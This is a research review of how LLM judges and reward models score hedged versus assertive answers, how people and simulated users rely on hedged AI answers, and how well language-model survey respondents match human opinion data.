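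They inspected the errors and found that some of the hedged sentences, especially in Hindi, were unnatural or ambiguous. They rewrote the templates and built a much larger test of 5,120 items, combining 320 questions with four language varieties (English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English), two styles (assertive and hedged), and right and wrong answers. The judge again had the reference answer, and this time it accepted 99.84% of the assertive right answers and 99.92% of the hedged ones.

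The new templates probably explain much of the change, but Datta and Baitalik also added 315 questions, and results from five questions can be unrepresentative. Rerunning the original five with the new templates would show how much the wording mattered.

The result also does not refute EMBER, because GPT-4o-mini was not one of EMBER's five judges and the answers here were single short sentences with mild hedges such as "I think" and "probably". It does show that a few badly worded items can make a judge look biased.

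Model judges can still penalize hedging when they score answers one at a time for quality. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven models scored hedged and confident answers to job interview questions, and every model scored the hedged ones lower. Llama-3.3-70B gave the hedged answers an average of 2.44 and the confident ones 3.74. Hedging may not account for the whole gap, because some of the confident answers also say more. For example, the confident answer about Big-O notation, a measure of how fast an algorithm's running time grows, adds that the notation helps engineers evaluate performance.

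### One answer at a time, or two together

Datta and Baitalik also had GPT-4o-mini compare two answers and choose the more correct one, with a tie allowed.

| Pair | Assertive answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged right, assertive wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

One judge accepted nearly every correct hedged answer when grading answers one at a time, but it never preferred a hedged answer to an equally correct assertive one. However, assertive wording almost never made up for an answer being wrong.

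A small preference can produce both results, because even a tiny difference in score can decide a direct comparison without changing whether either answer passes when judged alone. Suppose the judge gives an assertive right answer an internal score of 0.97, a hedged right answer 0.95 and an assertive wrong answer 0.05, and accepts anything above 0.50. Both right answers pass when judged alone. If the scores are steady, the assertive right answer wins every direct comparison with the hedged one, though only by 0.02. The hedged right answer still easily beats the wrong one.

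By the same logic, a hedge should matter more in single judging when an answer is near the threshold, for example because it only partly matches the reference. This may be one reason EMBER's longer answers were marked down more for hedging.

The pairs of wrong answers fit this account less well, since 89% of them ended in ties. Perhaps wording affects the verdict only after the judge has marked both answers correct. Datta and Baitalik suggest another explanation, that a direct answer looks more like the short reference answer. If they are right, the judge prefers a format rather than confidence itself.

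Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found the same contrast with other judges. For each pair of chatbot answers, they took the one a judge had liked less, rewrote it in an assertive tone, and had the judge evaluate the pair again. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the answers directly, and in 9% when it scored each from 1 to 7. When both answers followed the instructions equally well, the judges gave them identical scores 85 to 93% of the time, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of direct comparisons. Identical scores don't prove that a judge had no preference, because a seven-point scale can hide a small one.

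Direct comparison also has advantages. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) measured how often GPT-4o-mini agreed with human verdicts when it scored answers separately and when it compared them directly. On ordinary pairs, it agreed with people more often when comparing (67% against 62%). On pairs designed so that the worse answer looked better, it agreed more often when scoring separately (78% against 68%). Having the judge reason about each answer separately before comparing them raised its agreement on the deceptive pairs to 78%.

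Paired judging doesn't always make the penalty larger. EMBER's instruction-following items pair a right answer with a wrong one. When only the right answer had a weakener, GPT-4o's accuracy fell 5 points, from 93.3% to 88.3%, compared with 19 points on single answers. Llama-3-70B's fell 16.5 points, from 88.5% to 72.0%, compared with 3 points on single answers. The two parts of EMBER use different tasks, which may explain some of these differences.

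The penalty can be large enough to change which AI seems better. In another of Lee and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-70B preferred a stronger GPT model's answers to a weaker one's 58.6% of the time. After they added weakeners to the stronger model's answers, this fell to 22.8%.

Model judges can also favor hedged answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined how OpenAI's GPT-4V rated answers about images. In pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the others. This may be because careful answers about images are more accurate, but the paper also found that judges can favor longer, more hedged answers even when the visual content is the same. Researchers can't assume that one correction for hedging will suit every task.

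### What people choose

Nobody seems to have shown people Datta and Baitalik's pairs, and the indirect evidence on people's choices is mixed. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, analyzed public datasets in which people had chosen the better of two texts. People preferred texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. They also slightly preferred plain texts to those with strengtheners. These preferences are modest next to 1,276 wins to none, and hedging may not fully explain them, because the texts also differed in other ways.

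Training a model on such choices may exaggerate them. Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model, which learns from people's choices to score answers and is then used to train chatbots. It gave plain openings such as "The answer is" an average score of 4.03, openings with strengtheners 0.82 and openings with weakeners −1.86. None of the responses contained an answer, so only the wording could affect the score. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested newer reward models and found that their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer expressed uncertainty. The models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged, although the hedged version would be better for a reader.

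People's choices between advisors show the opposite preference. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People thought less of advisors who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a probability or called one outcome "more likely". When choosing between two advisors, they more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain. The one exception, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), was that participants disliked a "probably" from an advisor who otherwise seemed confident.

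The advice in these experiments was about events such as upcoming baseball games, where a 57% chance that the Cubs will win is better information than a prediction that they will. When the facts are settled and only the speaker is unsure, people might well choose the assertive answer. In that case, GPT-4o-mini could prefer the same kind of answer as people do, but far more uniformly.

### Perceiving doubt and penalizing it

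A judge's penalty for a hedge has two possible sources, which a simple formula can separate:

penalty = w × Δ

Here Δ is how far the hedge lowers perceived confidence, w is how much each unit of perceived confidence counts toward the verdict, and the penalty for hedging is Δ × w. Suppose that for people Δ is 0.30 and w is 0.10, so the penalty is 0.03. One model judge has the same Δ but a w of 0.50, and another has a Δ of 0.60 and a w of 0.25. Both have a penalty of 0.15, five times that of people. The first would still be a good rater of perceived confidence because its Δ matches people's, but the second would not because its Δ is twice as large.

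Models may well perceive hedges much as people do but weigh them differently. Strong models rank probability words in nearly the same order as people, and the newer ones tend to read slightly more confidence into hedges than people do. That difference alone should make their penalties smaller. Jeong and colleagues also found that a judge can detect a flaw without giving it the right weight. In 64 of 100 wrong paired verdicts, the judge's explanation correctly described the flaws of the answer it then chose. Those flaws were mostly failures to follow instructions, though, and a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict.

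The case that model judges perceive hedged answers differently from people rests mainly on how they read whole answers. Ghafouri and colleagues' rater ranked the less assertive explanations in an order that barely matched people's, and a judge may mistake "I cannot provide a definitive answer" for a refusal even when an answer follows. The format could also affect perception, since a hedge may stand out more beside an unhedged answer than alone.

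Neither explanation accounts for the penalty on strengtheners. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 82.6% of correct answers when they were stated plainly, 77.9% when they included strengtheners and 77.4% when they included weakeners. If perceived doubt caused the penalty, "I am certain" should not have lowered acceptance almost as much as "I'm not entirely sure". Extra wording probably causes some of the penalty regardless of its meaning.

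The stronger judges seem more likely to differ from people in how they weigh hedges than in how they perceive them, but the evidence is indirect because the studies of perception and the studies of penalties mostly tested different models. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving people and models the same tasks and the same answers. Each answer, right or wrong, would appear plain, with a mild hedge, with a strong hedge, with a strengthener, and with a neutral phrase of similar length. One group of people would rate how sure the AI seems, another would judge whether the answer is correct, and a third would choose between two versions, with ties allowed. The model would do each task in a separate conversation. If its confidence ratings matched people's but its verdicts did not, that would suggest it perceives confidence as people do but weighs it differently.

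Hosking and colleagues used a similar design, with separate groups of people rating assertiveness, errors and overall quality. They had reason to separate the groups, because people who saw a response paired with the wrong prompt reported more factual errors in it, even though the prompt has no bearing on whether a statement is true. If one person rated both the confidence and the correctness of an answer, one judgment could affect the other in the same way.

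The experiment would also need enough people to show that any human penalty is small, not just fail to detect one. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) did this for other surface cues, such as a note that most people favor an answer. It used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin. People's ratings stayed within 0.30 points of their ratings without the cue, while the judge's score fell by 1.56 points when the note about popularity was added. EMBER's margin of error is about 5 points, so a similar test could not rule out a human penalty as large as the 3 points Llama-3-70B lost on right answers.

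## Simulated users deciding whether to rely on an answer

Someone who reads "I'm not certain, but I believe it was Carl Bessai" has to decide whether to use the name or check it. *Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used a trivia game to measure that decision, which ratings of how sure an answer sounds don't measure. A later study gave the same game to language models acting as users.

In the game, a participant sees a question, such as "What is the capital of Estonia?", and the start of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", but not the answer itself. The participant either relies on the agent or chooses to look the answer up later. Relying wins points if the agent is right and loses points if it is wrong, while looking the answer up scores zero. The points did not affect anyone's pay. Because participants can't compare the agent's answer with what they know, they have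 to decide mainly from the opening phrase, the question and their experience of the agent.

The opening phrases are ones that nine publicly available models used most often. The researchers sorted them into strong markers ("I'm certain it's"), moderate ones ("I believe it's") and weak ones ("It could be"). They left out plain answers because their earlier research found that people rarely override them.

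In one experiment, 50 people played with five agents, one each for college mathematics, abstract algebra, philosophy, world religion and law. They relied on 83 to 90% of answers with strong markers, 50 to 60% of those with moderate markers and 6 to 15% of those with weak markers. The subject mattered much less. With moderate markers, for example, people relied on about 59% of answers in mathematics and algebra and 50 to 53% in the other subjects.

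Reliance also depends on what else the agent has said. In another experiment, one agent used strong and moderate markers and the other used moderate and weak ones. People relied on the same moderate phrases about 5 percentage points more often when they came from the agent that otherwise sounded unsure. A model rater that scores each answer separately would miss this effect.

### Giving the game to language models

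Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested whether simulated users make the same choices as people in the five-subject experiment. They had the experiment's 90 questions and 15 reliance rates, one for each combination of subject and marker strength. They did not know which marker had appeared with which question, so they assigned the markers themselves, keeping the original number of strong, moderate and weak ones in each subject.

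The researchers tried two ways of getting a decision. In the sampled version, each decision takes place in a new conversation, where a model reads the agent's specialty, the question and the opening phrase, then replies "RELY" or "LOOK_UP". The researchers repeated the whole set of questions 48 times with newly assigned phrases and calculated how often the model relied on the agent. They used four small models for this.

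In the other version, the model chooses between options A and B, and the researchers record the probability it assigns to each letter. This can show a weak inclination that never appears in the sampled choices. However, models may favor a letter or a position regardless of the option's content. Wang and Hu therefore asked each question twice, with "rely" as option A once and as option B once, and averaged the two probabilities of "rely". Swapping the options changed the reliance rates by 4 to 8 points on average, depending on the model, and by as much as 25 points for a single combination of subject and marker strength.

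The table shows results for four of the models. The reliance rates are averages over the five subjects.

| Who decides | Strong markers | Moderate markers | Weak markers | Average error in rates (points) | Rank correlation | Average error in subject effects (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 54% | 9% | | | |
| Qwen 7B, sampled | 10% | 13% | 0% | 42.6 | 0.51 | 12.0 |
| Phi 3.5 mini, sampled | 93% | 93% | 77% | 37.8 | 0.55 | 10.3 |
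| Qwen 72B, A/B | 35% | 22% | 0% | 30.9 | 0.87 | 19.6 |
| Mistral Small, A/B | 43% | 33% | 11% | 22.5 | 0.84 | 8.3 |

### Level, order and effect size

A simulated user can match people on how often they rely on answers (the level), which conditions lead to more reliance (the order), or how much reliance changes between conditions (the effect size). Matching people on one of these doesn't imply matching them on the others.

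The sampled models were very poor at matching how often people relied on answers. Qwen 7B looked up nearly every answer, and a smaller Qwen model looked up all of them. Phi 3.5 mini relied on most answers whatever the wording, including 77% of those with weak markers. Guessing the human average reliance rate of 50% for every condition would give an error of 27.2 points. Of all the models tested, only Mistral Small did better, with an error of 22.5 points.

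Several models put the 15 rates in an order similar to people's. Qwen 72B's rank correlation with people was 0.87. However, a ranking based only on the fact that people rely most on strong markers and least on weak ones, with no information about the subjects, is enough for a correlation of 0.94. Qwen 72B's result is therefore good evidence that it can tell strong markers from weak ones, but little evidence of anything more.

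The models predicted the direction of the effect much better than its size. Going from strong to weak markers lowered people's reliance by 77 points, but it lowered Qwen 72B's by 35 and Mistral Small's by 32. A researcher using either model would therefore underestimate how much a hedge reduces reliance by more than half.

The subject effects went wrong in the opposite direction for Qwen 72B, which exaggerated them enormously.

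| Subject | People, strong markers | Qwen 72B, strong markers | People, moderate markers | Qwen 72B, moderate markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College mathematics | 90.1% | 55.2% | 58.5% | 48.8% |
| Abstract algebra | 87.0% | 62.8% | 59.8% | 51.3% |
| Philosophy | 89.1% | 13.1% | 52.7% | 6.2% |
| World religion | 83.9% | 42.7% | 51.0% | 5.3% |
| Law | 83.3% | 1.8% | 49.6% | 0.3% |

With strong markers, people relied on mathematics answers 6.8 points more often than on law answers. For Qwen 72B the difference was 53.4 points.

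To summarize these errors, Wang and Hu compared every pair of subjects at each marker strength, which gives 30 differences, and averaged how far each model's differences were from people's. Mistral Small had the lowest error of the four A/B models, at 8.3 points. But assuming that the subject makes no difference gives an error of only 4.6 points, because the human differences are small. The tiny Qwen model that always chose to look things up also had an error of 4.6 points, lower than that of every other model in either version of the game.

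Wang and Hu estimate that even two human samples of this size would produce differences about 3.5 points apart. Since that is close to 4.6, the human experiment was barely large enough to measure the subject effects. By their calculation, only 8 of the 30 differences are clearly not zero, and in all eight people relied more on mathematics or algebra than on one of the other subjects. In the A/B version, Qwen 7B got the direction right for seven of the eight, but simply assuming that people trust computers with mathematics would have given the right direction for all eight.

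Changing a simulation can also bring its reliance rates closer to people's while making its estimated effects less accurate. When Wang and Hu gave the sampled models short descriptions of users, such as how often they check answers, Phi 3.5 mini's error in reliance rates fell from 37.8 to 20.0 points. Its reliance on weak markers dropped from 77% to 35%, closer to people's 9%. But its error in subject effects rose from 10.3 to 17.2 points. In Li and Ji's climate experiment, changes that made the simulated answers more realistic could also make the estimated effects less accurate.

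### Swapping the agents' specialties

In the original game, each agent answered questions only in its own subject. If people rely more on mathematics answers, the reason could be the questions or the agent's specialty. Wang and Hu separated these two explanations for simulated users by pairing every question with all five specialties. For example, a question about the meaning of a term in Jain tradition might go to an agent that specializes in law. With three marker strengths and two option orders, this made 2,700 prompts for each of three models.

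Mistral Small relied on an agent 13.3 points more when the agent's specialty matched the question than when it didn't. The increase was 23.7 points for Qwen 72B and 6.9 for Qwen 7B. On religion questions, for example, Mistral Small's reliance was 49% for the religion agent and between 16% and 38% for the others. Averaging over all 90 questions hides this effect, because each specialty raised reliance on its own questions and lowered it on others. When the markers were strong, Mistral Small's average reliance was only 0.4 points lower for the mathematics agent than for the law agent.

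Nobody in the human experiment saw a mismatched agent, so there is no way to tell whether the 13.3-point increase is too large. People may well trust a specialist more within its field too, and it is reasonable to do so. The models' errors may come partly from reacting more strongly to some specialties than to others. Mistral Small's increase from a matching specialty ranged from about 4 points for law questions to 23 for religion questions, which may account for some of its apparent subject effects.

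Reliance also varied with the subject of the question. When the markers were strong, Qwen 72B relied on 26% of answers to mathematics questions and 2% of answers to law questions, averaged over all five specialties. Perhaps it relied more on an agent when it found the question easy, but Wang and Hu did not measure how well the models could answer the questions themselves.

### How far the results can be trusted

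The missing human records limit the comparison in two ways. The simulated users would have faced a slightly different test if, for example, the original game happened to pair strong markers with easier questions in one subject. Wang and Hu also had no records of individual choices, so their estimate of 3.5 points for two human samples assumes that all the choices were independent. But each person made 90 choices, and some people probably relied on the agents much more than others. The estimate is therefore uncertain, though that uncertainty could hardly explain errors of 20 or 30 points in the reliance rates.

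A greater limitation is the choice of models. All of them are openly available and far behind the best current models, and the largest has 72 billion parameters. Wang and Hu also ran that largest model in a compressed form, which may have affected its choices. No one seems to have published results from the same game with a frontier model. The A/B version needs only 540 prompts, so it would cost little to run on any model whose token probabilities are available, and the sampled version works with any model.

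### Simulated customers

Researchers have tested stronger models in conversations with customer-service agents. These tests mostly use τ-bench, a benchmark in which a customer asks an AI agent to do something like exchange a keyboard or change a flight. A language model usually plays the customer. The tests show whether a simulated user can take a person's place over a whole conversation, though the customers don't decide whether to believe a hedged answer.

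*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) replaced the simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The study used 18 shopping tasks of varying difficulty, chosen by how often the agent had succeeded in five attempts with GPT-4o as the customer. GPT-4o also played the agent throughout. The agent succeeded 50% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% of the time with Americans, so the simulation got the overall success rate nearly right.

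The results for individual levels of difficulty were much further apart, by 15.1 points on average. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with simulated customers, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers.

Some of that gap may be due to chance. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and the task will then be classed as one it always fails. More attempts, with people or with simulated customers, would probably show a higher success rate. Seshadri and colleagues used the same five attempts both to sort the tasks and to represent the simulated results, so this kind of error would make the two groups look more different than they are. When they reran the simulation with an instruction to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks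 changed difficulty level, which also suggests that the levels aren't very stable.

The comparison between groups of people doesn't have this problem, because everyone faced the same tasks. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real results was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Asking the simulated customers to be less polite reduced the gap for speakers of African American Vernacular English by 4.9 points but increased it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English.

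The choice of simulator also affects the results. The same agent's success rate on all 115 shopping tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

A larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), compared 451 people with 31 simulators, including GPT-5.1. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulators tended to give more information at once and complain less, which made the agent's job easier. They also differed from people in how they expressed doubt. For example, GPT-4o sounded uncertain in 14.6% of its messages, twice the rate for people. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, so a frontier model would not necessarily do well in the Rel-A.I. game.

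### Newer models and real conversations

The closest test with frontier models examines whether users object to what an AI tells them. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real conversations in which a chatbot disagreed or agreed with something the user believed. Simulators read each conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. Another model then labeled whether each real and simulated message disputed what the chatbot had said or insisted on the user's position.

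| Who wrote the next message | Objected after disagreement | Objected after agreement | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |

GPT-6 Luna objected after disagreement roughly as often as people did, but it objected just as often after agreement. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 objected more than twice as often as people did, but the effect of disagreement on how often they objected was closer to the human effect. The choice of simulator therefore depends on whether a researcher wants to know how often users object or what makes them object. The Claude results come from only about 200 conversations, so the exact differences are uncertain.

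GPT-6 Luna's objections depended mostly on whether the chatbot was right. After the chatbot disagreed with the user, Luna objected 21% of the time if another model judged the chatbot correct and 49% if that model judged it incorrect. Real users objected 19% and 24% of the time. After the chatbot agreed with the user, Luna's rates were further apart, at 16% and 58%, compared with 7% and 12% for real users. In one conversation about black holes, the chatbot agreed with a user's mistaken argument. The real user repeated the argument, but Luna, writing as that user, explained why it was wrong.

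This resembles the prior-knowledge bias of model raters. If simulated users behave similarly, they may accept a hedged answer that is right and reject a confident one that is wrong, for reasons that have little to do with the wording. The Rel-A.I. game reduces this problem by hiding the answer, which users would see in an ordinary chat.

Huang told Luna to use only the knowledge the user had shown and to respond to whether the chatbot agreed. Luna then corrected the user's own beliefs less often, which brought the effect of disagreement close to the effect in humans. But it still objected to about half of the challenges judged incorrect. Giving it examples of real users' replies made the level more realistic but did not improve the effect of disagreement.

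Models assigned nearly all of the labels in this study, which is a weakness. With one alternative judge's labels, the effect of disagreement was almost the same for Luna and people, but that judge labeled only 100 conversations. Luna often answered a challenge by restating its request, and counting some of those replies as objections would narrow the gap between Luna and people. The effect of correctness was more robust and remained when Huang counted all such replies as objections.

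Simulated users also have trouble turning down an offer. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared real and simulated replies in 374 sales conversations between an AI agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Among customers who eventually didn't buy, 25.1% of the real replies resisted the sale, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The simulated non-buyers more often weighed up the offer or asked about the price. For customers who did buy, the simulated replies were close to the real ones.

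Chen then told the simulator that it could be impatient or uninterested. This cut its overall bias to about a fifth, but the simulator still didn't distinguish well between people who would buy and people who wouldn't, and it made the eventual buyers too reluctant. Similarly, telling a simulated user to be skeptical of AI answers might lower its average reliance to the human level without making it doubt the same answers that people doubt.

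### Ranking systems with simulated users

Simulated users can be adequate for predicting which of several AIs people would prefer or rely on most, even when they fail in other ways, and many researchers need only that. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries judged four chatbots, and GPT-4o simulated each of them in the same experiment. The simulation reproduced the overall ranking of the chatbots. But it predicted individual judgments far less well than people's own repeated judgments did, and the position in which a chatbot appeared influenced it more than it influenced people. Ranking four chatbots correctly is weak evidence that the same simulator could rank fifteen combinations of wording and subject, because a ranking of four has few chances for error.

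The tests that researchers use to approve simulators can also miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten faults into a simulator based on GPT-5.6 Terra, such as accepting broken work or favoring one agent. None of four existing sets of tests detected more than six, and all four missed the favoritism, even though it changed the agents' scores and ranks. The researchers' own tests detected all ten. When the researchers used these tests to compare six simulators, the one that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that behaved most like real users.

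A simulator that gets a ranking right may also represent only some kinds of users. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) grouped conversations by how the user behaved, then compared how often each kind of behavior occurred among real and simulated users. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, two sets of real users scored 0.028 for coding conversations and 0.020 for writing. The best scores among 24 simulators, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, were about 0.25 for coding and 0.41 for writing. A mixture of simulators with different habits was closer to real users than either simulator alone. Asking a single simulated user 50 times whether it would rely on an answer is therefore a poor substitute for asking 50 people, some of whom will check almost everything and others almost nothing.

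## What simulated survey respondents get wrong

Pollsters and market researchers also use language models in place of people. They give a model a description of a person, called a persona, and have it answer a survey question as that person would. A model answering this way is called a simulated respondent, and a survey may use hundreds or thousands of personas. Researchers could use the same method to estimate how confident "I'm not certain, but I believe Carl Bessai was the producer" sounds to different readers. So far they have mostly tested it on opinion questions, where they can compare the answers directly with large human surveys.

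### From a persona to an answer

The persona usually comes from a real person's survey record. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, found 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion among respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large survey of US citizens. They turned each combination into a short description, such as "You are male. You are Hispanic. Your highest education is a Graduate degree." They then asked the model the survey's own question about abortion or immigration, with its numbered options. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents*, also include background on the survey, such as its year and region, and sometimes a few worked examples.

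A model can answer a survey question by picking one option or by stating a probability for each. Researchers can also read the probabilities the model assigns to the option numbers, as Li and colleagues did. The choice of method can change the results considerably.

Argyle and colleagues (2023) made the original case for the method, using GPT-3. As Li and colleagues describe it, Argyle's team wrote a first-person backstory for each participant in several rounds of the same election survey, then had the model predict that person's vote or list words describing political groups. They didn't ask the model for its own opinion, because the text it learned from doesn't represent the public. They reasoned that a model that has learned how people of a given background think should give that group's answers, given the right backstory. A set of backstories with the same mix of backgrounds as the population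 should then give the population's answers. They called this property algorithmic fidelity.

Simulated respondents worked well for vote choice. *AI-generated survey data*, an online overview of this research, lists correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 between simulated and real votes, but also a failure for independents. A backstory that includes a party nearly reveals the vote, so the model has to infer more for independents.

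### The best evidence in favor

Park and colleagues (2024) replaced the short backstory with a long interview. They simulated 1,052 people this way and tested the simulations on the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes. The simulations had a normalized accuracy of 0.85, which is their raw accuracy divided by how consistently people repeat their own answers when asked again. For example, if people repeat 80% of their answers, 0.85 means that the simulation gets 68% right. This scoring is fair because no simulation can be expected to predict people's answers better than they do themselves. In economic games, where people make choices about money, the interviews gave no advantage.

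Simulations of particular people are often called digital twins. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites earlier twins with a raw accuracy of 72%, which is 88% of people's consistency with their own answers. Kinzinger (2026) built twins from a German household survey, and the best version answered 78.8% of held-out questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.590.

Models can also predict the results of experiments. According to QUT, an Australian university, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the answers in 70 US experiments with almost 120,000 participants, and the predicted results correlated strongly with the real ones. A strong correlation means the model can distinguish large effects from small ones, but its predictions could still all be too large or too small. The models in Li and Ji's climate experiment estimated effect sizes poorly.

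Accuracy figures are also hard to interpret without a simple baseline. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared language models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. On ten GSS questions, the table and the best of four models were each right 58.9% of the time, while a regression on the same demographics reached 62.2%. On 16 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, the table was right about 39% of the time and the models 17 to 28%. The models were given only a person's demographics, so the comparison is not evidence against twins built from interviews. But it shows that a high accuracy figure may reflect how predictable the questions are.

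### Too little variation

Bisbee and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 personas from the election survey and asked how warmly each persona felt toward various social and political groups. Li and colleagues report that the average ratings could look much like people's, but the answers varied less. Regressions relating respondents' characteristics to their ratings also gave wrong results. *AI-generated survey data* lists 48% of the coefficients as wrong, some with the opposite sign. A researcher who checked only the averages would have missed these errors.

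Newer models' ratings also vary less than people's. In *AI as Respondent*, Peng, Aassve and Cavalli had five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, rate short descriptions of families by how close each family came to the ideal. The human ratings came from 5,186 people in China and 5,906 in the United States. The models mostly ranked the descriptions as people did, giving higher ratings to families with better communication and higher incomes. But the variance of their ratings was 1.1 to 2.1, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 for people.

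Low variance makes a survey look more precise than it is. With 1,000 ratings and a variance of 2.5, the standard error of the average (the typical error due to chance) is √(2.5/1,000) = 0.05. With a variance of 1.1, it is 0.033, so the reported margin of error would be a third too narrow. The margin would also leave out any systematic error in the model, which more simulated answers can't reduce.

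Li and colleagues suggest that models' answers vary too little because training rewards likely answers. A model is most likely to match a random member of a group if it always gives the group's most common answer, as in the tests on probability words.

Their results on immigration fit this explanation. About 55% of the real respondents chose to let unauthorized immigrants stay and eventually qualify for citizenship if they met certain requirements. A program that gave this answer for every persona would match a randomly chosen person about 55% of the time, which is how often each of the four models did. The models' answers barely represented the other 45%, whose views ranged from deporting all unauthorized immigrants to imposing no penalties.

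### Whose opinions the answers resemble

Even without a persona, a model's answers are closer to some people's opinions than to others'. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared the answers of GPT-3 and related models with Pew Research Center surveys, including the answers of 60 demographic groups. According to *AI-generated survey data*, every human group was more representative of the public than any of the models. Training on human feedback, which makes a model more helpful as a chatbot, made the match worse.

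Personas are supposed to correct this skew, but they may do so better for some groups than for others. In 2026 Pew built digital twins of its own survey panelists from their profiles and earlier answers. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. Large errors for a group don't necessarily mean that the model leans toward the views of that group's opponents, because the errors could go in either direction.

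### Groups that look too alike

The word "flattening" has two meanings in this research. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) use it for portraying members of an identity group as more alike than they are. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) uses it for shrinking the differences between groups.

Wang, Shan and Ku tested 11 openly available models on two surveys of Americans, one about economic inequality and the other about national identity. For each respondent, a model got eight earlier answers and 15 demographic facts, then answered other questions from the same survey. When two groups of real people clearly differed by at least 5 points, the difference between the models' answers for those groups was typically about a fifth as large (a median ratio of 0.21 in both surveys).

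The prompts gave the models enough information to do better. A regression trained on other people's answers, and given the same facts about each respondent, recovered 74% of the size of the differences in one survey and 55% in the other. For example, the share of people who thought the federal government should not make it a priority to reduce economic inequality was 20 points lower among Black respondents than among White respondents. The regression estimated a 17-point gap, while seven of the 11 models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. However, the regression can't replace a survey, because it needs human answers to the question it predicts.

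The models reproduced 76% of the group differences in people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, but only 22% of those in attitudes. This is plausibly because income and age largely determine whether someone has savings, whereas people with the same income and age can have very different attitudes. Models also reversed some differences in attitudes by religion. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven models put atheists higher.

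Wang and colleagues also tested whether the models relied on a respondent's earlier answers or demographic profile by pairing each respondent's answers with someone else's profile. Among real people, those with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own investments outside a retirement account. In the simulated answers, the difference was 51 points when the researchers grouped them by the income in the prompt, but 2 points when they grouped them by the respondents' actual incomes. A simulation can therefore reproduce a well-known group difference while using almost no information about the individuals in the group.

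Larger models did somewhat better. The researchers also tested GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on the inequality survey, and the best model overall reproduced about 60% of the group differences, compared with 82% for the regression.

### Groups that look too different

Chen and colleagues found the opposite error. They measured how much of the variation in answers depends on which group a person belongs to:

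η² = variation between groups / total variation

η² is the share of the variation in people's answers that their group explains, from 0, where knowing the group doesn't help to predict the answer, to 1, where the group determines it. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. For attitudes to the roles of men and women, the figure was about 10% in the human answers and 60 to 69% in the simulated ones.

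The simulation also got the size of the gaps between groups wrong. On whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points, while simulated ones differed by 74. A company that used single answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find the group with the strongest opinion would have picked the wrong group for 50% of the combinations of question and demographic trait in the GSS, and for 72% in the World Values Survey.

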